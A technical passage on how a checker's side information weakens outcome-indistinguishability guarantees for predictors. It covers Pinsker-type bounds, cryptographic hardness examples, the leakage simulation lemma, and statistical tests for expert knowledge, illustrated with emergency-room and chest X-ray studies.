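Information theory gives a limit on this quantity. The *entropy* of an outcome measures uncertainty about it. In units called nats, which use natural logarithms, a fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. The *conditional mutual information* I(Y; Z | X) is the average drop in entropy when someone who already knows X learns Z as well. It also equals the average *relative entropy* between the probabilities q(X, Z) and q(X), which is the extra penalty, on a logarithmic scale, for forecasting with q(X) when the true probability is q(X, Z). Pinsker's inequality says that if two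 probabilities of the same event differ by d, their relative entropy is at least 2d² nats. Averaging over patients gives

extra advantage ≤ E|q(X, Z) − q(X)| ≤ √(I(Y; Z | X) / 2).

If a predictor has tolerance ε against a class that includes the averaged tests, its tolerance against checkers who know Z is at most ε plus this square root.

Half of the patients with random registration numbers have outcome 1, and the predictor answers 1/2 for all of them. Suppose a nurse who has met these patients guesses each one's outcome and is right 80% of the time, whichever outcome the nurse guesses. Given the guess, the true probability of outcome 1 is 0.8 or 0.2, so the prediction of 1/2 is always off by 0.3. A checker who accepts a file if its outcome matches the nurse's guess accepts 80% of real files and 50% of drawn ones, an advantage of 0.30. The guess reduces the entropy of the outcome from 0.693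 to 0.500 nats, so it carries 0.193 nats of information, and the bound is √(0.193/2), or 0.31.

The table shows the same calculation for better and worse guesses.

| How often the guess is right | Information (nats) | Bound on extra advantage | Best advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
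| 100% | 0.693 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Because of the square root, even a little information in Z can raise the bound substantially. The bound keeps the extra advantage below 0.01 only if Z carries less than 0.0002 nats, about 1/3,500 of the information in a coin toss.

These advantages are for a single file, and a checker with a stack of files can do much better. With twenty files, a checker can accept the stack if at least fourteen outcomes match the nurse's guesses. A checker who follows this rule accepts about 91% of real stacks and fewer than 6% of drawn ones.

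The bound is less tight when the informative fact is rare. In the chest X-ray example, the predictor gives a 0.3 chance of cancer. Suppose this is exactly right for patients with that record, but a tenth of them have been coughing up blood, and 75% of those patients have cancer, compared with 25% of the rest. For a doctor who knows about the symptom, the prediction is off by 0.45 for a tenth of the patients and by 0.05 for the others. The doctor's best advantage is therefore 0.09, while the bound allows 0.16. With a tolerance of 0.1, this failure would go undetected, even though the prediction is badly wrong for the patients who cough up blood.

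A predictor that still uses only X can be trained to reduce the doctor's advantage, but here that would break the ordinary guarantee. If it answered 0.25 instead of 0.3, it would be right for nine patients in ten and off by 0.5 for the tenth, which would reduce the doctor's best advantage to 0.05. But 30% of patients with this record have cancer, so an ordinary test, which previously had no advantage, would now also have an advantage of 0.05. To minimise the advantage of someone who knows Z, a predictor has to give the median of q(X, Z) among patients with the same record, whereas the ordinary guarantee requires the mean. In the nurse's case, changing the prediction doesn't help, because every prediction between 0.2 and 0.8 leaves the same advantage of 0.30.

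If the predictor gives the correct probability p for patients with a certain record, a checker has the largest advantage when Z is the outcome itself. That advantage is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.42 when p is 0.3, and only about 0.02 when p is 0.01. Outside knowledge therefore weakens the guarantee most where the representation leaves the outcome uncertain.

Informative side information does not always increase the best advantage. Suppose the predictor in the nurse's case answered 0.1 for everyone. Half the patients have outcome 1, so an ordinary test would have an advantage of 0.4. If we split the patients by the nurse's guess, the prediction is too low by 0.7 for one half and by 0.1 for the other, which also averages 0.4. The guess doesn't change what the best test does, because the prediction is too low in both groups.

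### Facts that follow from the record but are hard to work out

When I(Y; Z | X) is zero, Z is harmless to a guarantee that covers tests with unlimited computing power, but it can break one that covers only tests with limited computing power, as an example from number theory shows.

Suppose each record contains two whole numbers, N and a. N is the product of two large primes, which the record does not list. The outcome is 1 if a is the remainder when some square number is divided by N. A quick calculation, known as the Jacobi symbol, rules out many values of a, so suppose a is chosen at random from the rest. Exactly half of these remaining values are remainders of squares.

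For N = 21, the remaining values are 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and 20. Of these, only 1, 4 and 16 are remainders of squares. Someone who knows that 21 is 3 × 7 can rule out 5 immediately, because it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and no square does. A similar check on each prime settles every case and remains fast for primes hundreds of digits long. Cryptographers have long assumed that, without the primes, no efficient procedure does noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser and Micali built an encryption scheme on this assumption in 1982.

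If the assumption holds, a predictor that answers 1/2 for every record passes all efficient tests. But a checker who has the two primes as Z can work out each outcome, giving an advantage of 1/2. Z adds no information in Shannon's sense, because N and a already determine both the primes and the outcome. A checker with unlimited computing power could work them out without Z. Dwork and colleagues allow for this when they note that a representation may contain the necessary information in a form that is infeasible to interpret.

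The bound still holds, but it limits only how far the checker's advantage can exceed that of the averaged test. Here the averaged test would have to factor N to find the right primes for each record. The averaged test also has an advantage of 1/2, but it is outside the class that the guarantee covers.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that takes such limits into account. It defines uncertainty as the smallest average logarithmic penalty that any model in a stated family can achieve, and information as the drop in that penalty when the model is given the side information. If the family contains every possible model, this is Shannon's definition. One of the paper's examples is a message encrypted with RSA, a public-key system. With unlimited computation, either the plain or the encrypted text can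 be recovered from the other, so both carry the same Shannon information about the message's topic. But a language model can predict the topic from the plain text and learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. By this measure, the primes in the example above give an efficient checker 0.69 nats of information, although their Shannon information is zero.

The gap between the two measures can be very large. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. A k-bit seed gives an n-bit output a Shannon entropy of k bits. They prove that the entropy for an observer limited to polynomial time exceeds n − 2 − nε bits, where ε is the largest advantage any efficient test has against the generator. With a 256-bit seed, a million bits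 of output and an ε of one in a million, the entropy would be 256 bits for an unlimited observer and more than 999,990 for an efficient one, although anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the whole string.

People often have this kind of side information without doing the hard computation. Someone who multiplied two primes knows the factors of the product, and a programmer who planted a bug knows where it is. Neither needs to be capable of more computation than the tests in the class.

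Views about which problems are hard can also change. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that the agents had found a cheaper way to factor these older keys, while keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. If a guarantee against all efficient tests had relied on one of the broken assumptions, it would have been false from the start, even though nobody had yet written down the test that refuted it. A guarantee for a specific list of tests avoids this risk but covers fewer tests.

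The argument could use a hard problem other than factoring. Lattice cryptography, for example, relies on geometric problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers, but it did find a new quantum attack on some structured lattices.

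### People as a fixed class of bounded tests

These results bear on an appealing argument about human checkers. Because a person can do only so much reasoning in a working day, one could choose a class of tests that includes every computation a person could do in that time, certify a predictor against the whole class, and conclude that no person could tell the predictor's outcomes from real ones.

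The conclusion doesn't follow, because limiting how well people reason doesn't limit what information they have. In the nurse's case, the class of all tests on X and the outcome has an advantage of zero, even with unlimited computing power. A person who can only compare the nurse's guess with the outcome has an advantage of 0.30. Making the class larger can't close this gap, because its tests still don't have access to the guess.

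Building the nurse's guesses into the tests, as a table with one entry for each patient, would require too many cases to be practical. The table would turn Z into fixed advice, which a larger class can cover. But it grows by one bit with every new patient, and by the calculation above, each bit requires checking about 555 more cases. The auditor would therefore need hundreds of times as many cases as there are patients in the table, and the table still wouldn't cover patients the nurse had not yet met. Fixed advice is practical when the same few bits serve many patients, but the nurse makes a separate guess for each one.

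The class of tests would also have to stay fixed while the checkers' knowledge changes. A certificate issued in June might cover everything a hospital's doctors could work out from its records. If a new scanner in July gives the doctors images that the predictor doesn't receive, they may begin to catch errors they could not have caught before, even though neither the predictor nor their ability to reason has changed.

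The certificate remains true whatever anyone knows, because it describes how X and Y are related on average. Among patients with the X-ray above, 30% still have cancer after a doctor learns that one of them coughs up blood. An insurer who sees only the records can rely on the prediction as much as before.

The prediction is also useful to the doctor who knows more. In the X-ray example, a quarter of patients with cancer cough up blood, compared with one in 28 patients without cancer, so the symptom multiplies the odds of cancer by seven. A prediction of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7, which the symptom raises to 3 to 1, giving the correct probability for these patients, 0.75. If the prediction had wrongly been 0.2, the same calculation would have given about 0.64.

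## When side information is short enough to simulate

In the X-ray example, the doctor's side information is a single yes-or-no fact, whether the patient has been coughing up blood. The predictor never learns it, but somebody could forge it by writing a plausible yes or no into each file. Cryptographers have proved that if the side information Z is short, a program that uses fairly little computation can always forge it well enough to pass every test of limited size. This result is called the *leakage simulation lemma*. It preserves one version of the guarantee for checkers who know Z, but a single bit of real side information can still break the version that people usually have in mind.

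### Forging a hint

The name comes from attacks on hardware. A chip that encrypts data draws slightly more or less power depending on its secret key, and an attacker who measures this learns a few bits about the key. Write Z for the leaked string, which is l bits long, and W for everything else a test sees. The real connection between W and Z may be as complicated as you like. For any size s and tolerance ε, there is still a randomised function h such that every test A of size s or less obeys

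|Pr(A(W, Z) = 1) − Pr(A(W, h(W)) = 1)| ≤ ε,

and the cost of h exceeds that of the tests by a factor that depends only on l and ε.

The function h does not have to predict Z correctly. Suppose each record contains a product N of two secret primes and a number a, and Z is one bit, which is 1 if a is the remainder when some square is divided by N. Working out Z seems to require the primes. A forger can instead toss a coin, which gives the wrong bit half the time, but no efficient test can distinguish the forged bits from the real ones if the usual assumption about such numbers holds. Now suppose Z is the two primes. A test can multiply them and compare the product with N, so the forger would have to factor N. This Z is hundreds of digits long, and the lemma gives no useful guarantee at that length.

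The forger also needs all the information the test uses. The nurse in the earlier example guesses the outcomes of patients with random registration numbers and is right 80% of the time. A forger who has just the registration number can only guess at random, so a test that compares guesses with outcomes will show that they match half the time instead of 80%. A forger who also has the outcome can forge the guesses perfectly by copying the outcome with probability 0.8 and flipping it otherwise.

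### Correcting the forgery until no test catches it

The lemma goes back to 2009, when Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved a version for functions with a single bounded number as output. Their more efficient proof uses essentially the loop with which Dwork and colleagues later built their predictors. It starts from a fair coin for every W and, as long as some test still catches the forgery, corrects h by ε times that test's output. With outputs on a scale from −1 to 1, the loop ends within 1/ε² rounds, or 100 for a tolerance of 0.1. The finished h is a weighted sum of at most 100 tests, which is why it costs only about 100 times as much as one of them. (The sum can drift outside the scale, so the full proof clips it and keeps account of the overflow.)

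The tests of Trevisan and colleagues take only W as input, while a checker sees W and a real or forged Z. For one bit this makes little difference, because a test's advantage depends only on how its answer changes when the bit changes, which is a function of W. Longer strings need more work. Jetchev and Pietrzak extended the result to l bits in *How to Fake Auxiliary Input* (2014). Their h keeps a probability for each of the 2^l possible strings. When a test distinguishes the forgery from the real string, h shifts probability toward or away from the strings the test accepts more often than average, depending on the direction of the error. Measuring against the average keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1.

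A correction of this kind can push a probability below zero, and Jetchev and Pietrzak's published repair for that was wrong. Skorski (2015), in *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited*, found that their proof treated as constant a number that changes with W and is hard to compute. The program has to carry that number from one round to the next, which makes its size grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Their proof that h is about 2^(3l)/ε² times as complex as the tests therefore fails. A second argument in their paper, based on the min-max theorem of game theory, still works and gives 2^(4l)/ε⁴ once a missing factor is restored.

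Skorski also found a repair that works. In each round the program corrects only the most negative probability, setting it to zero and subtracting the amount added equally from the other strings' probabilities. Some of those may become slightly negative, but the total negative probability stays small, and rescaling at the end removes it. The computational overhead is of order 2^(5l)/ε².

A neater solution, from Hu and Vadhan (2025) in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, avoids negative numbers altogether, so nothing needs repair. It gives each string a score, corrects the scores, and turns them into probabilities by taking exponentials, which are never negative, and dividing by the sum. The proof tracks a relative entropy that starts at no more than l · ln 2 and falls by at least ε²/4 each round, so about 2.8 · l/ε² rounds are enough. With a tolerance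 of 0.1, that is about 277 rounds for one bit and 27,700 for a hundred.

The number of rounds grows only in proportion to l, but the work in each round grows exponentially with l, because the program has to update a score for every possible string and needs the test's result for each.

### What each further bit costs

*On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* (Chen, Chung and Liao, 2018) gives the best general bound so far, reducing the factor to about 2^l/ε². The table compares the bounds for a tolerance of 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

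| Bound on the cost of h relative to the tests | 1 bit | 10 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetchev and Pietrzak, corrected: 2^(4l)/ε⁴ | 160,000 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 2.6 × 10^124 |
| Skorski: 2^(5l)/ε² | 3,200 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 3.3 × 10^152 |
| Chen and colleagues: 2^l/ε² | 200 | 102,400 | 1.3 × 10^32 |

Based on the last row, if each test takes one second, forging one bit takes a little over three minutes, forging ten bits takes about 28 hours, and forging a hundred bits would take 4 × 10^24 years.

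Better mathematics is unlikely to change this by much. Chen and colleagues also prove that their factor is the best possible, up to logarithms, for any simulator that runs the tests without examining how they work and meets one further mild condition. Jetchev and Pietrzak give a more concrete reason why the simulator's work has to grow like 2^l, based on ciphers such as AES, the standard method for encrypting data. Suppose W contains a message and its encryption under a secret 128-bit key, and Z is the first 100 bits of the key. A test that has Z can try all 2^28 possible endings, about 270 million, and check whether any of them encrypts the message correctly. To pass this test, a forger has to find the first 100 bits without help. If nobody can do much better than trying keys, that takes up to 2^128 attempts, or 2^100 times the work of the test.

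A hundred bits is about two words of plain English at the rate used earlier, a million bits to 20,000 words. The number of bits depends on how many different values Z could take, however long each takes to write down. A doctor who ticks one of 1,024 boxes supplies ten bits, even if every box has a paragraph beside it. A patient who may say anything supplies far more than a hundred bits. Some conversations are still easy to forge, for instance because the patient only repeats what is in the record, but the lemma gives no practical assurance of this. A yes-or-no hint always takes little computation to forge at ordinary tolerances.

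Cryptographers care more about ε than about l, since they want advantages as small as 2^−40. Skorski's example is a cipher designed to survive leaks, built on AES with a 256-bit key, which runs for 16 rounds and leaks three bits in each. For an advantage of 2^−40, the bounds with ε⁴ in them prove no security, while Skorski's proves security against attacking circuits of size up to 2^66. But for ten bits and a tolerance of 0.1, Skorski's bound is the worse of the two. The second paper, *A New Approximate Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography* (2015), uses a simpler proof and reduces the older bound to 2^(2l)/ε⁴, which is about 10^10 in that case.

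### The outcome as a leaked bit

The lemma does not require Z to be side information. For example, W can be the patient's record X, and the leaked bit can be the outcome Y. The forger is then a predictor that assigns each record a probability and tosses a coin with that probability, and the lemma becomes outcome indistinguishability for tests with no access to the predictor. In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) observe that multiaccuracy, which fairness researchers arrived at separately, is equivalent to the 2009 condition of Trevisan and colleagues.

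Hu and Vadhan strengthen the lemma so that the tests may also see the probabilities from which h draws. For one bit, this is outcome indistinguishability with sample access, which Dwork and colleagues had already proved. What is new is the extension to outcomes with many values, such as which of 1,024 diagnoses a patient turns out to have. Their simulator's size grows polynomially with the number of values. (They measure a test by the cost of its verdicts on all the values together. A test that examines one value at a time can cost up to 2^l times as much by that measure, so their result doesn't contradict the lower bound of Chen and colleagues.)

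Multicalibration is nearly the same as sample access for yes-or-no outcomes, but the two differ when outcomes can take many values. One version that Hu and Vadhan derive sorts patients into about (1/ε)^(2^l − 1) groups. At a tolerance of 0.1, that is ten groups for a yes-or-no outcome and 10^1023 for an outcome with 1,024 values. They prove that some growth exponential in the number of values is unavoidable, even with a single very simple test.

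All these simulators are larger than the tests they pass. Trevisan and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general, because for any given size, there are functions that no simulator of that size can imitate against somewhat larger tests. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, partly escape this limit by proving that every one-bit function has a simulator that passes even polynomially larger tests, at a constant tolerance. The simulator's size depends on the function but never exceeds a fixed ceiling. An auditor with more computing power than the predictor might therefore still find nothing, provided the auditor works only from X and an outcome.

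### Two audits with side information

Combining the lemma with outcome indistinguishability covers checkers who know Z. The combination below is new to this report, but both of its steps are standard.

Let h be a simulator of size s′ that generates the side information Z from the record X and the outcome Y, so that every test of size s accepts (X, Y, Z) and (X, Y, h(X, Y)) with probabilities that differ by at most ε₁. Suppose the predictor p satisfies outcome indistinguishability with tolerance ε₂ against all tests of size s + s′, and let Y′ be the outcome drawn from p. Let A be any test of size s that takes the record, an outcome and side information as input.

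1. Replace the real Z with h(X, Y). By the lemma, A's acceptance rate changes by at most ε₁.
2. Replace Y with Y′ everywhere, including in the input to h. Running h and then A is itself a test on a record and an outcome, and its size is s + s′. By the guarantee for p, its acceptance rate changes by at most ε₂.

So A's advantage in distinguishing (X, Y, Z) from (X, Y′, h(X, Y′)) is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Requiring p to withstand tests as large as h is not circular, because the lemma bounds the size of h independently of p.

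A total tolerance of 0.1 can be split into two parts of 0.05. With one bit of side information, h is then about 800 times as large as the checker's test, by the bound of Chen and colleagues, and p has to withstand tests of that size. A predictor can be about 1/ε² times as large as the tests it withstands, so p would be about 320,000 times as large as the checker's test. With ten bits, p would be about 160 million times as large.

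This result holds for what I will call the *regenerated-Z audit*. The checker receives either a real file with real side information or a file in which the predictor generated the outcome and the side information was then made up to match. In the X-ray example, the auditor draws cancer with probability 0.3, then draws the symptom at the rate for patients with cancer (1/4) or without it (1/28). Each combination of symptom and outcome is then as common in invented files as in real ones, so the doctor has no advantage.

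In a *real-Z audit*, the checker keeps the real side information and sees it next to an outcome drawn from the predictor. The advantages calculated earlier are for this audit. They are 0.09 for the doctor who knows about the blood, 0.30 for a checker with the nurse's guess, and 1/2 for a checker who knows the outcome, which is a single bit. All of them fall to zero in the regenerated-Z audit. When Z is the outcome, for example, h copies the drawn outcome into Z, so the checker's memory of how the patient fared always matches the drawn outcome.

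Keeping the side information short protects the predictor only in the first of the two audits. In the real-Z audit, protection depends on how much Z reveals about the outcome, and even a short Z can reveal it completely. The two audits are easy to confuse because both give the checker side information and an outcome from the predictor.

Cryptographers draw a similar distinction when defining how unpredictable a secret remains after part of it leaks. Roughly, a secret has k bits of *pseudoentropy* if no bounded test can distinguish it from something that nobody could guess with a probability above 2^−k. When the attacker also holds some leaked information, the strict definition allows a substitute for the secret but keeps the real leak, while the relaxed definition allows substitutes for both. Jetchev and Pietrzak prove that, under the relaxed definition, leaking l further bits reduces pseudoentropy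 by at most l bits, with some loss in the size of the tests and the tolerance. Their proof uses much the same two replacements as above. The bound fails in general for the strict definition, and they cite a counterexample by Krenn and colleagues. The real-Z audit is harsher than even the strict definition, because that definition lets the substitute depend on the leak, whereas a predictor draws its outcome without access to Z.

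The regenerated-Z audit describes some real situations. For example, a hospital might train staff on invented patients, using a program to generate each patient's outcome and bedside notes together. If the notes are limited to a few checkboxes, the lemma gives a reason to expect that trainees could not tell these files from real ones. Someone would have to build h from past cases with Z recorded.

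Ordinary oversight is much closer to the real-Z audit. The patient mentions the blood because of the illness, regardless of the prediction, and nobody changes the remark afterwards to match the prediction. The doctor therefore has to compare the model's 0.3 with a real symptom. Similarly, when a board member remembers a patient's death, no auditor can replace that memory with one that fits the drawn outcome.

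## Statistical tests for knowledge the model lacks

Statisticians can test whether a doctor knew something that the representation X does not contain, even if nobody can say what it was. The test uses the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome, both of which hospitals record. Hospitals usually don't record the side information Z, such as what a patient says while dressing. If they did, statisticians could estimate directly how much Z reveals about the outcome beyond X.

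### What an expert's predictions reveal

Write Ŷ for the expert's prediction. It may be a probability, or a decision that amounts to a prediction, such as admitting a patient to hospital. In their 2023 paper on auditing experts, Alur and colleagues test the null hypothesis that

Y is independent of Ŷ given X.

For admissions, this means that among patients with the same record, those the doctor admits are no more likely to need hospital care than those the doctor sends home. The doctor's decision can depend on the record, side information and chance. The record is the same for all these patients, and chance is unrelated to the outcome. If the decision still predicts the outcome, the doctor must be using side information, unless the decision itself changes the outcome, which is a serious concern in medicine.

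Given the model's inputs X, the expert's prediction Ŷ cannot carry more information about the outcome Y than the side information Z behind it: I(Y; Ŷ | X) ≤ I(Y; Z | X). A positive result therefore sets a minimum on what the expert knows, but a negative result is weaker evidence, because an expert may know an important fact and ignore it.

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still know something the algorithm can't learn, so comparing their accuracy doesn't test for such knowledge. Alur and colleagues show this with an invented example. The outcome is X + U plus random noise, where X lies between −2 and 2 and U, which nobody records, lies between −1 and 1. The algorithm is given only X and predicts X, which is the best possible prediction without U. The expert sees both numbers but notices only their signs, and predicts the sum of +1 or −1 for each, plus some noise. The algorithm's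 mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67, or 1.92 after the best linear rescaling of the expert's predictions. A manager who looked only at accuracy would replace this expert, even though the expert knows the sign of U, which no algorithm can learn from X.

### Swapping predictions between similar cases

Alur and colleagues call their procedure ExpertTest. It needs past cases with a record, an outcome and an expert's prediction for each.

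1. Pair the two cases with the most similar records, then the two most similar of those that remain, and so on until there are L pairs.
2. Calculate the expert's loss, for example the number of wrong predictions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions, leaving the records and outcomes where they are. Calculate the loss again.
4. Repeat step 3 K times with new coin tosses, and find the share of the K losses that are lower than the expert's real loss, settling ties at random.
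5. Reject the null hypothesis if this share is at most a chosen threshold α, such as 0.05.

If the two records in every pair are identical and the null hypothesis is true, the expert was equally likely to have made each pair's two predictions the other way round. The real loss is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 losses, and the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1). This bound holds without a model of how the expert thinks or a particular algorithm to compare the expert with.

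Alur and colleagues ran ExpertTest repeatedly on simulated data from their example, with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs per run. At a threshold of 0.05, it detected the expert's knowledge of U in 94% of runs. When they also matched the cases on U, so that the expert no longer had any extra information, the test gave a positive result in 3% of runs.

Noise in an expert's decisions makes the expert's knowledge harder to detect, but it doesn't create the appearance of knowledge that isn't there. Alur and colleagues cite research showing that judges gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by a university football team. A football result has no bearing on what the young person does later, so it adds noise to the judges' predictions without making them correlate with the outcome.

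Imperfect matching is a more serious problem. Suppose a doctor admits everyone whose systolic blood pressure is below 90, and ExpertTest pairs a patient at 85 with one at 95. The doctor admits only the patient at 85, who is also slightly more likely to be seriously ill. Over many such pairs, the doctor will appear to know something beyond the record, although they used only the blood pressure recorded in it.

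Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most

α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1),

where ε measures the worst mismatch. It is the largest amount by which the true probability of a swap, given the two records and the two predictions, departs from 1/2. With 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, the mismatch adds 0.095 to the limit. That is a worst case, but a simulation shows that the problem is real. They created 500 cases with three features each and an expert who had no side information. When ExpertTest had to pair all 500, it raised a false alarm in every run.

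Using fewer pairs leaves out the poor matches but weakens the test. In another simulation, the record was useless and an expert had to work out which of two matched cases had outcome 1. With 150 pairs, ExpertTest had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right about 60% of the time, but with 25 pairs the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the same chance of detection.

Every additional feature makes close matches rarer. With d features, the distance between paired cases shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases. Halving that distance takes about eight times as many cases with three features and 512 times as many with nine. This kind of matching is impractical for raw X-ray images. Other methods may work better with many features, but Alur and colleagues point to a 2018 proof by Shah and Peters that no test of conditional independence works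 without assumptions. ExpertTest assumes that experts treat nearly identical cases in nearly the same way.

### Emergency-room patients with identical scores

Alur and colleagues applied ExpertTest to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency rooms with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and combines nine items, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. The record X held those nine items, and Ŷ was the physician's decision to admit or discharge. The outcome was 1 if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days. The outcome was 1 for about 42% of patients.

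The physicians admitted 86% of patients, and their decisions matched the outcome in 55% of cases. A rule that admits everyone with a score above 7 would have matched it in 79%. These figures overstate the rule's advantage, because it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed care, while the physicians sent home about 1%. But a more cautious rule, admitting everyone with a score above 1, would have sent home only 2% of those patients and still matched the outcome in 60% of cases.

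The physicians' decisions were no more accurate than a simple sum, but ExpertTest gave strong evidence that the physicians knew something relevant that the sum left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine items, swapping the two decisions usually left accuracy unchanged, because both patients had the same outcome or the physicians had made the same decision about both. In 42 pairs, the physicians had admitted the patient who turned out to need care and discharged the one who did not, so a swap would have made both decisions wrong. A swap would have corrected both decisions in only 2 pairs. If the physicians had known nothing relevant beyond the nine items, these 44 pairs should have split roughly evenly. The probability of a split at least this favourable to them would then be less than one in ten billion.

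The advantage this knowledge would give a checker can be estimated from the same counts, although Alur and colleagues do not do so. If a predictor gives the exactly correct probability for every combination of the nine items, and a checker accepts a file when its outcome matches the physician's decision, the checker's advantage is twice the average covariance between Y and Ŷ among patients with the same nine values. The product (Y₁ − Y₂)(Ŷ₁ − Ŷ₂) for two such patients has the same average value. It is +1 for 42 of the 1,000 pairs, −1 for two and zero for the rest, so the estimated advantage is 40/1,000, or 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.013.

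That is a small advantage, enough to break a guarantee with a tolerance of 0.01 but not one with a tolerance of 0.05. The advantage is probably smaller than the physicians' knowledge would allow, because they admitted nearly everyone. If a physician suspects that one of two patients is much sicker but admits both to be safe, this data doesn't show the suspicion.

One objection is that the score rounds its measurements. Two patients with the same rounded blood pressure may have different exact readings, and a physician who looks at the exact numbers could tell them apart without any outside facts. Alur and colleagues therefore also matched the patients in two other ways. The table shows the results for 1,000 pairs, with the advantage calculated as above.

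| Basis for matching | Swaps that make the record worse | Swaps that make it better | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine items, as rounded for the score | 42 | 2 | 0.040 |
| Total score only | 36 | 3 | 0.033 |
| Nine items with exact measurements | 36 | 6 | 0.030 |

With exact measurements, no two patients were identical, but the pairs were very close and the result hardly changed, so rounding is unlikely to explain it.

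Even so, the score's nine items are a small part of a hospital record. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous but don't count towards the score. Only some patients' records list them. The study shows that physicians knew something the score lacked, but it can't show that a model with access to the whole record would have lacked it too.

The proviso about decisions that change outcomes also applies here, because only a patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure there. Admission therefore makes one kind of adverse outcome easier to record, and physicians could seem to predict that outcome even if they were guessing. At these hospitals, a specialist usually decided on the procedure after the emergency physician had decided on admission, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The records also omit patients who went home and then sought treatment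 in another hospital system, so the study counts those discharges as correct.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked which of these patients the physicians knew more about. Exact matching could not answer this because, in a sample of 2,893 of the patients, the nine items produced 669 different combinations, most of them shared by only a handful of people. Answering the question requires larger groups of patients who are similar but do not match exactly.

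### Groups that look alike to a whole class of models

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues replace identical records with groups in which no model of a stated class can predict the outcome. A set S of records is *α-indistinguishable* for a class F of models if every model f in F obeys

|Cov(f(X), Y given X in S)| ≤ α.

Patients in such a group may have very different records, as long as the differences don't help any model in F to tell who will have outcome 1. Multicalibration produces these groups by making a predictor capture everything that models in F can find. Among patients who then receive roughly the same prediction, those models can tell almost nothing more about who will have outcome 1.

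If the expert's predictions still vary with the outcome inside a group, the expert knows something that the models don't capture. Suppose that some yes-or-no model f in the class explains all the expert's success there, so that Y and Ŷ are independent given f(X). Alur and colleagues prove that the covariance between Y and Ŷ in the group is then at most √(α/2) in absolute value. A larger covariance shows that no such model explains all the expert's success.

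A short calculation gives a stricter limit. If only f connects the expert's predictions with the outcome, then within the group

Cov(Y, Ŷ) = Cov(Y, f(X)) · (average Ŷ where f(X) = 1, minus average Ŷ where f(X) = 0).

The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and Cov(Y, f(X)) is at most α in absolute value, so the covariance between Y and Ŷ is also at most α. When α is 0.02, this lowers the limit from 0.1 to 0.02, so the test can detect much weaker knowledge.

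In the follow-up on the emergency-room patients, Alur and colleagues took F to be all *regression trees* with up to three levels, which sort patients by a short sequence of yes-or-no questions. This reduced the 669 combinations to seven groups. Among 724 patients they had set aside, the physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within groups. But adding those decisions to the predictions reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference within the margin of error. The physicians' extra knowledge was easier to detect than to use, as one would expect if it gives an advantage of about 0.04.

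### Reading the same X-ray differently

The covariance test can give a positive result even when the expert has no outside facts. Alur and colleagues studied 500 chest X-rays that had been examined by eight radiologists and classified by eight leading algorithms from a public competition. They used the majority opinion of five radiologists as the true answer and tested the other three as the experts. For atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, the three radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well overall.

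On 148 of the 500 X-rays, however, all eight algorithms answered "yes", so their answers could not help distinguish between these patients, and α was zero. The published percentages imply that, according to the panel, 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. The three radiologists correctly cleared 18, 20 and 8 of the 42. The same percentages give covariances of about 0.055, 0.041 and 0.025 between each radiologist's answers and the panel's.

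The radiologists also wrongly cleared 17, 29 and 7 of the 106 patients with the condition. Two of them therefore corrected one more error than they introduced, and the other introduced nine more than they corrected. An expert can add information to an algorithm's answer even if replacing that answer with the expert's would produce more errors.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did. They could not have known about a cough, an earlier scan or a conversation with the patient, so they added only a different way of reading the image, which a larger class of tests would cover. The comparison with eight particular algorithms is weak evidence of what current models would miss. The true answers also came from radiologists looking at the same images, so some of the agreement may reflect habits that radiologists share rather than the state of the patient's lung.

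In a second task from the same paper, people saw more than the models did. Volunteers looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape room and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The models received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and the spread of their ages. Alur and colleagues built a predictor that no regression tree with up to five levels could substantially improve. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of volunteers. Yet within each of the three sets of photographs that the predictor rated alike, the volunteers' guesses still predicted success, even when the volunteers had seen no examples beforehand.

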